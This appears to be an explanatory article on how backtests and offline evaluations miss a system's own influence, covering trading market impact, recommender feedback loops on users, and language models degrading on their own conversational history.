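Suppose a policy correctly predicts that a stock will rise by 50 basis points. Assume that daily volatility is 2 percent, Y is 1, and $1 billion of the stock trades each day. The price climbs along a square-root curve while the policy buys, as Bouchaud and colleagues say it does in practice. The average height of that curve is two thirds of its final height, so the average cost is two thirds of the final impact. The table includes only the cost of buying and assumes that the impact has faded by the time the policy sells.

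| Order as a share of daily volume | Final impact (basis points) | Average cost (basis points) | Net gain (basis points) | Profit | Profit in a backtest without impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 37 | $37,000 | $50,000 |
| 6.25% | 50 | 33 | 17 | $104,000 | $313,000 |
| 10% | 63 | 42 | 8 | $78,000 | $500,000 |
| 25% | 100 | 67 | −17 | −$417,000 | $1,250,000 |

The backtest ignores impact, so its profit keeps rising as the order grows. When impact is included, profit peaks at an order of 6.25 percent of daily volume and turns into a loss at about 14 percent. The last row is outside the range where researchers usually observe the law, so its exact figure is not very reliable.

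The peak comes where the final impact equals the predicted gain, because the last share bought then costs as much as it will fetch. Writing g for the predicted gain, the best size is

Q/V = (g / Yσ)².

Even at this order size, which is the most profitable, impact removes two thirds of the gain that a backtest without impact predicts, whatever the values of g, Y and σ. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order shrinks to 1.6 percent of daily volume and the profit to $26,000.

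An impact model with the wrong constant can be nearly as harmful as no impact model. Because Y is squared in the formula, a backtest that assumes a Y of 0.5 recommends an order four times as large as it would with a Y of 1. That order is 25 percent of daily volume, and the backtest predicts a profit of $417,000. If Y is really 1, the fund loses $417,000. Published estimates of Y vary enough that an error of this size is quite possible.

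### What agents learn under different costs

The example holds the prediction fixed and varies only the size, but a learning agent can change its whole trading strategy in response to the costs it faces in training. Abbade and Costa tested this with five standard reinforcement learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3). The agents traded NASDAQ 100 stocks on daily data from 2010 to January 2026, with the last tenth kept for testing. One set of agents paid a flat 10 basis points per trade, and another paid according to the Almgren-Chriss terms.

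In one version of the task, the agent chose what share of its money to hold in each stock. After tuning, the total returns in the test period were as follows.

| Algorithm | Flat fee | Impact model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% | 28% |
| A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| SAC | 30% | 29% |
| DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| TD3 | 26% | 32% |

In the first version, TD3 went from last place under the flat fee to first under the impact model. In a second version, where the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell, PPO had the best return under the flat fee, at 34 percent, but returned only 25 percent under the impact model. TD3 rose from 24 to 30 percent. A fund that used the flat fee to choose an algorithm would have picked PPO in both versions, even though TD3 did better than PPO under the impact model.

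Behavior changed more than returns did. With its default settings, TD3 replaced 19 percent of its portfolio each day under the flat fee and spent about $200,000 a day on trading, which at 10 basis points implies about $200 million in daily trades. Under the impact model, it replaced 1 percent a day and spent $8,000. Almost all of the saving came from trading less. The return fell only from 22 to 18 percent, so most of the extra trading under the flat fee had added little.

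Charging the agent for its market impact didn't remove its tendency to trade too much. Under the impact model, a PPO agent with default settings increased its average order from 1 to 2.4 percent of a stock's daily volume during training, and its daily turnover rose from 2.2 to 7.9 percent. Tuning the settings kept both much lower.

Both arms of this experiment are simulated. The impact model adds a charge and a price shift to recorded prices, using constants that its designers chose. The results show that the cost assumption changes what agents learn, but they don't show what any agent would have earned in a real market. The experiment also tested each agent only under the cost rule it had trained with. Scoring the flat-fee agents under the impact model would have shown how much of their return came from ignoring their own effect on prices. Abbade and Costa ran each combination once, so luck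 in training might explain gaps of a few points, but it is very unlikely to explain a 25-fold drop in costs.

### A selling program that raised its own input

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

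High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then resold them to each other, which the two agencies called a "hot-potato" effect. This raised trading volume even though few lasting buyers had arrived, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. From 2:41 the price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

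The program wasn't a trained policy, but it made the no-influence assumption. It treated volume as an independent measure of how much the market could absorb, even though its own sales were part of that volume. Suppose each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading in total as buyers pass it on. The program then sells another 0.09m contracts in the next minute. If m is 1, total volume settles at about 1.1 times normal. If m is 5, it settles at about 1.8 times normal, and if m is more than about 11, it keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. A backtest with recorded volume would not have shown these increases.

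The program's contribution to the crash is disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's volume. With a Y of 1 and volatility of 2 percent, the square-root law predicts a fall of 0.23 percent for an order that size, less than a twentieth of the actual fall. Other sellers clearly contributed, and US authorities later charged the trader Navinder Sarao with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. But buyers had also largely withdrawn by the time of the steepest fall. The law describes an average over ordinary days, when other traders replace the orders that have been filled, and it predicts the worst case poorly.

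### Many traders with the same history

A small fund can still face a large price impact if others act on the same signal. Suppose ten funds test the same rule on the same price history, and each decides to buy 1 percent of a day's volume in the stock from the earlier example. Each fund's backtest shows a net gain of 37 basis points, even with a correct impact model. If they all buy at the same time and the price responds to their total, each gains only 8 basis points, and with 25 funds each would lose money.

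The price probably responds to the total, since other traders can't see who is buying. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) shuffled the identities of traders in the Tokyo data to create artificial large orders out of different people's trades, and these had the same impact as the real ones.

Old market records include the effect of crowding at the time, but not the effect of people who have studied the records since. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 patterns that academics had reported as predicting stock returns. The returns from trading on them were 26 percent lower after the original data ended, and 58 percent lower after publication. Some of the patterns were presumably flukes, which would explain a drop as soon as the original data ended. The further drop after publication suggests that readers weakened the patterns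 by trading on them.

Traders who hold the same stocks can also sell at the same time. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that resembled those of many hedge funds. It lost almost 7 percent in three days and regained most of the loss on the fourth. They hypothesized that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly and pushed down the prices of stocks that similar funds held. A fund could not have seen this danger in its own order records.

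### Language models in live markets

Backtests have an additional flaw when the trader is a language model. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about what happened that month (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Several groups have therefore moved to live markets, where the outcomes are not yet known.

Testing on live prices removes this flaw, but it can still leave out the agent's influence on those prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models current prices and news for 50 days and let them divide their money among US stocks or contracts on Polymarket, an online betting market. The software filled these simulated trades at the observed price, which made the test the simplest kind of backtest, run in real time. Yu and colleagues justify this by saying that individual trades have a negligible effect on assets as heavily traded as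 Nvidia shares. That is convincing for Nvidia, but less so for a bet on whether a particular cryptocurrency will lose its link to the dollar.

In the first of its real-money Alpha Arena contests, held in October and November 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that simulated trading can't reveal all the difficulties of execution. One of these is adverse selection, the tendency for others to accept a trade when they know more than the trader offering it. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42 and 59 percent.

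A second round gave eight models $10,000 each in each of four two-week contests on US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. The models traded synthetic tokens that track the stocks rather than actual shares, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Any impact from their trades would therefore have fallen first on the market for those tokens.

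These contests show how models behave when they pay real fees. Many traded too often, and models given the same prompt used very different strategies. Nof1 also found that trivial changes to the prompt had large effects. But the contests are too short to reveal much about skill. If a trader beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a yearly standard deviation of 20 points, it would take about 31 years of results to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports six weeks of foreign exchange trading by ten models with $100,000 each, in which Qwen gained 9.9 percent and DeepSeek lost 15.1 percent. An older version of DeepSeek had come second in Nof1's first contest.

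The contests provide even less evidence about market impact. In one example published by Nof1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided to buy 0.62 bitcoin when the mid-price was $107,982.50 and paid $108,026 per bitcoin. The difference is 4 basis points, or $27 for the whole trade. Some of it may be market impact, but bitcoin often moves this much in a minute without the trade, so we can't tell how much from a single example.

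Averaging over many trades would help, but *Order flow and price formation* (2021) warns that impact is so noisy that measuring it takes large datasets. For a $10,000 order in a stock with $10 billion of daily trading and 2 percent volatility, the square-root law predicts a final impact of 0.2 basis points and a cost of about 13 cents. Such a stock typically moves by about 10 basis points in a minute, so if each order took a minute to fill, an analyst would need about 20,000 orders for an 80 percent chance of detecting the impact. By comparison, the busiest model that ThinkAdvisor mentions from the second round of Alpha Arena made 1,418 trades.

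Nof1 plans to let ordinary investors build their own trading agents. If 10,000 customers each gave $10,000 to agents that bought the same stock at the same time, their orders would total $100 million. The cost per dollar would be about 13 basis points, 100 times the 0.13 for one account. A contest in which each model manages a single small account can't reveal this cost, however long it runs.

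## What does offline training miss about a recommender's effect on its users?

Standard offline training leaves out nearly all of a recommender's influence on its users. A recommender affects what people see, which affects what they click, and it may eventually affect what they like. This influence is slower and harder to measure than that of a large trading order, which moves a price within seconds at a cost the trader can measure in money.

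### From clicks to a score

Developers usually start with a log of what people clicked, watched or bought on a running service. They set some records aside as a test set and train a model on the rest. The model then ranks items for each user, and its score depends on how high it places the items that the user clicked in the test set. One common score, Recall@20, is the share of those clicked items that land in the model's top 20. A model that places 300 of 1,000 clicked items in its top 20 has a Recall@20 of 0.3.

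Offline training replays logged clicks, much as a trading backtest replays past prices. People mostly click on things they have been shown, so if the old recommender never showed a listener any jazz, we can't tell from the log whether she would have liked it. Offline testing also treats her later tastes as fixed, so it scores a model against her clicks in March even if the model's recommendations would have driven her away in February. It holds the catalog fixed too, so it misses any change in what musicians produce, such as shorter songs written because the new model favors them.

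Discussions of recommenders often confuse three effects. The first is the old recommender's effect on the log. If a music service's old recommender seldom showed jazz, the log will contain few jazz clicks, even if many listeners would have enjoyed jazz. The second is the new recommender's effect on later logs. If it shows more jazz, next month's log will contain more jazz clicks, and a model retrained on that log may recommend still more, even if nobody's tastes change. Only the third effect changes what people want, as listeners might come to like jazz because they have heard so much of it. A rise in jazz clicks is consistent with all three effects.

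### Training again and again on the system's own data

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is an early statement of the problem. *Algorithmic confounding* means that recommendations have already shaped the behavior in the log, so a model that ignores those recommendations treats their effects as the users' own preferences.

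Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users over 100 rounds, with ten new items in each round. Each user's enjoyment of each item was fixed, and the user could predict most of it in advance. In each round, users multiplied the enjoyment they expected from each item they hadn't tried by the item's rank in the list to the power −0.8, then picked the item with the highest result. They would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it at least 6.3 times as much. The order of the list could greatly change what users chose without changing their tastes.

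To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and shared four, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared the measured overlap with that of the same users under an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would enjoy each item.

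When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly more similar to each other than the ideal level, then drifted back to it. When the recommenders retrained in every round after the first ten, the excess similarity kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four realistic methods, which based recommendations on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns in everyone's choices. Users who became more like their partners also tended to enjoy their choices less, relative to the ideal. This is only a correlation, and a recommender that misjudges a user's tastes could cause both.

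In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials per method instead of ten, and got qualitatively similar results. The comparison between training once and training repeatedly is somewhat confounded, though, because a system that trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 rounds and had only 50 rounds to affect users.

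Newer simulations start from real records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They varied the share of choices that came from a recommender and retrained it periodically. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on the recommender had often consumed a wider variety. But when the researchers held the recommender's share fixed, individual variety fell over time with every recommender they tried.

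The recommender may not be responsible for all of that fall. How much users relied on it affected the level of variety more than the trend. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80 percent of the items they considered were already popular, either with all users or with that user, which could narrow their choices even without a recommender.

### Why held-out tests favor the old model

Suppose a service has shown film A to 900 randomly chosen people and film B to another 100. Twenty percent of those shown A clicked on it, as did 40 percent of those shown B, so the log has 180 clicks on A and 40 on B. A model that always recommends A matches 82 percent of the logged clicks, and one that always recommends B matches 18 percent. But showing B to all 1,000 people would have brought 400 clicks, compared with 200 for A. Scoring models by the share of logged clicks they match therefore favors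 the model that recommends what the old recommender showed most often.

Chaney and colleagues warn that this can distort research as well as business decisions. Many papers test new methods on data from MovieLens, a film site that recommends by comparing users' past behavior, and methods that work the same way will probably look better on its data than they really are.

In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) ranked many models with a standard held-out test, and again with a test that first grouped the feedback by how likely the old system had been to show each item. They compared both rankings with one based on feedback on randomly chosen items, using the Yahoo! and Coat datasets. The grouped test's ranking agreed with the randomized ranking 14 percent better than the standard test's did on Yahoo!, and 40 percent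 better on Coat. A small minority of heavily promoted items had distorted the standard results. Importance weighting addresses the same problem by counting clicks on rarely shown items more heavily.

Random exposure fixes the problem in the film example, because the service would learn that B gets more clicks per showing, but random exposure doesn't reveal what happens after the service has promoted B for a year.

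### How production systems bring the problem back

A company knows everything its own recommender used to make a decision, so in principle it can correct for the recommender's effect on the logged data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary engineering undoes this advantage.

Suppose an advertising system identifies which visitors are parents and shows a toy ad only to them. Parents, who make up a fifth of visitors, click on it 10 percent of the time. Other visitors would click on it 1 percent of the time. Both groups click on a phone ad 5 percent of the time. The company then trains a simpler model that has no data on who is a parent. The toy ad has a 10 percent click rate in the log, so the new model shows it to everyone. The ad's click rate drops to 2.8 percent, which is lower than the phone ad's.

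In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, an error of this kind lasted only one day because the model retrained each night on the previous day's log. It lasted much longer in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. One version used the extra information, the other didn't, and both trained on their combined log. The simpler version performed badly throughout the test, which would have made the extra information look more valuable than it was. Giving each version its own log solved the problem but left each with less data. Similar errors can occur when separate teams predict clicks and sales from different facts about the visitor. These examples are simulated, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not how much it costs real companies.

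### Users who notice the recommender

A log also records how people behaved toward the old recommender, and they may behave differently toward a new one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model someone who knows that recommended content affects her opinions and sometimes refuses to click for that reason. Her opinion x lies between −1 and 1. After a click it becomes

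xₖ = αx₀ + βxₖ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)u,

where x₀ is her original opinion, xₖ₋₁ her latest one and u the position of the recommended content. If she doesn't click, she drifts back toward x₀.

Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and a user starts out fully opposed to a bill (−1) while the platform keeps recommending articles in favor of it (+1). If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at −0.14, close to neutral. If she gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1. She could instead click less only when her opinion has drifted further than she likes, which keeps it within a chosen distance of her original view while she still gets some enjoyment from the platform.

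This work is theoretical, with numerical tests, and its model assumes that users return to an original opinion. But it identifies a real difficulty for offline training. A recommender would probably treat the user's missing clicks as a lack of interest in the topic, when she was limiting the recommender's influence on her. A model trained on those clicks could also misjudge how she would respond to a recommender she trusted more.

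### How well do offline scores predict live results?

The German online retailer OTTO ran one of the larger public tests. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. In 2024 they randomly divided OTTO's users into five groups, gave each group a different balance for two weeks, and recorded about 26.5 million impressions.

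A setting with a 1 percent higher Recall@20 brought about 0.9 percent more clicks per impression. It also lowered the share of clicks that led to an order by about 0.2 percent, so orders per impression would have risen by roughly 0.7 percent. Another offline score measured how often the clicked items in the model's top 20 were later ordered. It predicted the share of clicks that led to an order in the right direction, but much less precisely. A 1 percent higher score went with a 1.3 percent increase in that share (95 percent interval 0.3 to 2.2).

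So offline scores can be quite informative, but this was an easy case because all five groups used the same model with the same training data. Resemblance to the old recommender distorts offline scores most when a company compares different kinds of models, which this experiment didn't do. Wilm and Normann also cite earlier work in which offline scores failed to predict live results.

The OTTO results don't show how much of the gap comes from influence, but they do show that some of it has a simpler cause. Recall@20 counts clicks, but shops want sales. A model that is better at attracting clicks may attract more people who are only looking, so a smaller share of clicks could end in an order even if the model changed nobody's tastes. Chance, seasonal changes and new products also make offline scores differ from live ones.

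The timing of a gap between offline and live results also helps narrow down its cause. The old recommender's influence on the logged data can mislead a company from the first hour of a live test, and the results on Yahoo! and Coat suggest that this influence matters a good deal when ranking models. Users also react to a new list immediately, since they tend to click on items near the top. But the new recommender can't learn from their reactions until it retrains, and lasting changes in taste presumably take longer still. These slower effects can't explain a poor first day, only a gap that develops later, and many live tests end before then.

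### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

One experiment followed users long enough to detect such a delayed effect. In 2022 a large Chinese short-video app ran a one-week campaign of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed 200,000 users, half of them from a randomly chosen treatment group. If people in that group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender ranked the clips higher until it had shown them one. About 18 percent of the treatment group saw a clip during the week, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

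Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75 percent that week, and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had changed rather than the users' tastes. Showing the clips let the system collect reactions to content it had rarely offered, and it then adjusted its recommendations. In the following weeks, people's feeds shifted toward categories that celebrity fans had also tended to watch, such as games and anime. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but the increase spanned nearly all categories. If the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for celebrity content and similar categories. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's change to the recommender did not affect,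 stayed the same.

The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds rose by only 0.6 percent of its usual level, while the share of games rose by 3.9 percent. This pattern would be odd if the system had discovered a hidden demand for celebrities. The estimates also imply that seeing a clip raised a person's late-night use by 93 percent that week, a large effect for a video of less than 30 seconds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the clips may have made people more attached to the app in general.

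Whatever the mechanism, nobody could have predicted this result by replaying logs from before the campaign, because those logs contained too few reactions to such clips. An analyst who saw only the rise in viewing might also have concluded that the app had made people like staying up late.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

To show a change in preferences, an experiment has to measure something other than clicks on the recommended items. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix made a category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent for randomly chosen groups of about a million users each. This is a good way to measure how prominence affects viewing, but an increase in viewing wouldn't by itself show that preferences had changed. People may watch more unscripted shows while these are at the top of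 the screen and stop when something else replaces them.

Asking people directly is one alternative. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a system's prediction that people would like or dislike a song shifted their ratings of it, particularly when they trusted the system. But this shift could fade within an hour.

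Most of the large experiments concern political attitudes, which researchers can measure with surveys. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered some people three suggestions from the same side as that video and one from the other, while others got two from each. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. In a fourth experiment, they found no substantial effect from showing people increasingly extreme videos.

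Experiments on working platforms lasted longer. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents right after reading posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed. But it also cites a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how users felt about political opponents in general over up to three months.

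The clearest evidence of an effect comes from a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter), reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

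Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after the switch. Their chronological feeds therefore still contained posts from those activists.

This asymmetry matters for the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which also switched the algorithm off. If a feed has already changed whom people follow or what they believe, removing it for a few weeks may show no effect even though introducing it had one. But the X result may not apply to other platforms, because X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. A feed that ranked posts differently might have moved opinions in another direction or not at all.

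Together, the experiments make it unlikely that recommenders quickly and dramatically change most people's political views, but they show that a feed can change opinions on current issues within weeks. They provide much less evidence about tastes in music, films or hobbies, where people may hold weaker views and have less reason to resist. It is a separate question whether a recommender can learn to shift preferences because doing so increases clicks.

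### What short experiments cannot rule out

Effects too small for an experiment to detect could add up. Suppose that half an hour of slanted videos moved the average viewer by a thousandth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If the effect accumulated without fading, daily viewing would move people by more than a third of a standard deviation in a year. It might well fade, as it does in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model when people stop clicking, but a single session can't show whether it does. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, notes that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size. With 1,500 people in each group, that size is about a tenth of a standard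 deviation.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If slanted recommendations moved 1 percent of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. On a platform with 2 billion users, that 1 percent would be 20 million people. Deeper commitments may also change more slowly than opinions on current issues. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that shifts in party identity may take much longer than an experiment lasting several weeks.

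A longer experiment with more people would help with all of these problems, but it would still miss how creators respond. If a feed promotes angry videos, creators have a reason to make more of them. The treatment and control groups choose from the same supply of videos, so both would see more angry ones. The difference between the groups could then be zero even if the feed had changed everyone.

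## What is missing when a language model is trained and tested on recorded conversations?

A recorded conversation shows how people reacted to someone else's replies, just as a click log shows how they reacted to an old recommender. A language model trained on such records learns to predict what comes next. In use, it writes half of the conversation, and each of its replies becomes part of the input for the next. The records therefore can't show how users would respond to this model or how it behaves after its own mistakes.

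### The two-box problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one result of this gap with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

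The model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing what the expert knows. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then predicts the contents as before, it assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize there, although the true probability is one half.

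The mistake lies in how the model updates on its own action. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. *Conditioning* on the action means treating it as an observation of the expert:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. But the model chose blindly, so it had a one-half chance of opening box 1 in either case. *Intervening* on the action, written do(a), takes this into account:

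P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same distinction with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, but she learns nothing about the season from turning it on.

The error disappears if the model is given the prize's location before it chooses. It then opens the right box, as the expert would. Its choice adds no information about θ, which is already known, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. More records of the original kind would not help, because even in a billion expert games every opened box would contain the prize.

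The false certainty is harmless in this game, because the model could only guess anyway, but it does harm when the model has to choose repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Seeing the expert pull an arm therefore multiplies the odds that it is the best by six, and seeing the arm pay nothing divides those odds by three. An imitator that treats its own pulls as the expert's will double its odds that an arm is the best each time it pulls that arm and gets nothing.

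In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, this imitator settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those runs it pulled that arm 19 times. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

In conversation, the hidden fact is whatever the original writer knew. Suppose support staff look up each order before writing "your parcel left on Tuesday". A model trained on their chats may produce that sentence without looking anything up, then continue as if someone had checked. Giving the model access to the order records and training it to use them would remove the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the user's messages reveal most of what the writer knew, and large when the messages are ambiguous. Their analysis best fits a model that has only learned to continue text, but today's assistants also go through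 other kinds of training.

### How errors build on each other

Imitation can also go wrong when nothing is hidden. Competent people make few mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of how to recover from one.

Suppose a model makes a new mistake in 1 percent of its replies. If mistakes had no effect on later replies, a conversation with 50 replies would contain an average of 0.5 bad ones. If each mistake spoiled every later reply, the average would be about 11, and about 40 percent of conversations would end with a bad reply. In that case, while errors are rare, the average number of bad replies grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Halving the error rate would reduce the average from about 11 to 6. Keeping the error rate at 1 percent but giving the model a 50 percent chance of recovering at each turn would reduce it to about 1.

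*On-policy data*, which the policy being trained produces itself, contains the mistakes that the policy needs to recover from. In the DAgger algorithm, a student policy acts and an expert says what to do in the situations the student reaches. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar scheme for the two-box problem. The model chooses an action and continues from there, but training scores it on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. So it learns from histories in which its own past actions are no evidence about the hidden fact. Without the expert, adding the model's output to its training data would only reinforce its errors.

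A log can't replace the expert here. If the recorded expert turned left and the model turns right, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a record that begins with a right turn doesn't solve this, because that expert may have known something different.

*TurnWise* (2026) reports that training on synthetic multi-turn conversations significantly narrowed the gap between open models' performance on single messages and on longer exchanges. This is good evidence for training on conversations, but weaker evidence for using on-policy data in particular, because synthetic conversations are on-policy only if the model being trained wrote the replies.

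### Do a model's own replies make it worse?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models 627 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database. The models received each task either in a single message or in pieces over several turns. Splitting the tasks lowered average scores by 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues cite other studies that reduced such losses with reinforcement learning or by resetting the history.

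The loss has at least two possible causes. Scattered information is harder to put together, and the model's early replies may mislead it later. To isolate the second cause, Li and colleagues took the finished conversations and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". They replayed the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the average loss.

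This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. The edit raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts were useful. On tasks graded pass or fail, it turned 51 percent of the failures into passes and 15 percent of the passes into failures.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than on the single-message version. In 64 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Chance explains part of that figure, because they tried about six replacements per conversation, and a conversation chosen for its poor result will often go better on a second attempt. To account for this, they reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without the replacements. Of 219 replacements, 57 gave a better result than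 the unedited rerun, 35 gave a worse one and 127 made no difference. This shows that a model's own replies cause some of its failures.

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) directly compared fixed and self-written histories in long Chinese conversations. They tested 17 model configurations with three kinds of history: the model's own earlier replies, replies written by GPT-5.5, and the user's messages alone. The table shows average scores out of 100.

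| Skill tested | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a detail mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keeping track of revised facts | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Not acting until conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Average | 54.0 | 61.5 | 57.9 |

(The paper gives 68.0 as the average for GPT-5.5's replies, which doesn't match its own scores for the three skills.)

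The second row shows a feedback loop within a conversation. A model might summarize a plan using an old budget, and the text it reads next then contains both the old figure and the correct one, so it may use the wrong one. Deleting all the replies helped as much as substituting better ones, so the models' own replies were probably the main problem. In the first row, good replies helped. If a user mentions cat hair on the couch, a strong assistant may respond with an explicit rule to avoid plants that are toxic to cats, which is easier to find 40 turns later. The third row hardly changes, and Ye and colleagues attribute those failures to a general tendency to act too soon.

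A test with a fixed history can therefore hide differences between models. On revised facts, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the thinking version of Kimi K2.5 by 24 points when each model's history contained its own replies, but by only 5 points when both histories contained GPT-5.5's. On remembered details, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with its own replies and fourth with GPT-5.5's. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison once, with one model as the judge, so differences of a few points may be noise. *TurnWise* found that lower-quality replies in the history changed models' scores but usually not their overall ranking, so a fixed history may be good enough for choosing the best model overall.

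### Conversations that respond to the model

Replacing a model's replies in a recorded conversation doesn't change the user's messages. In Li and colleagues' replays, if a user had asked a question because of a misleading reply, the same question still appeared after that reply was replaced with "Acknowledged". They note that their results don't account for how users would have adapted to the changed replies.

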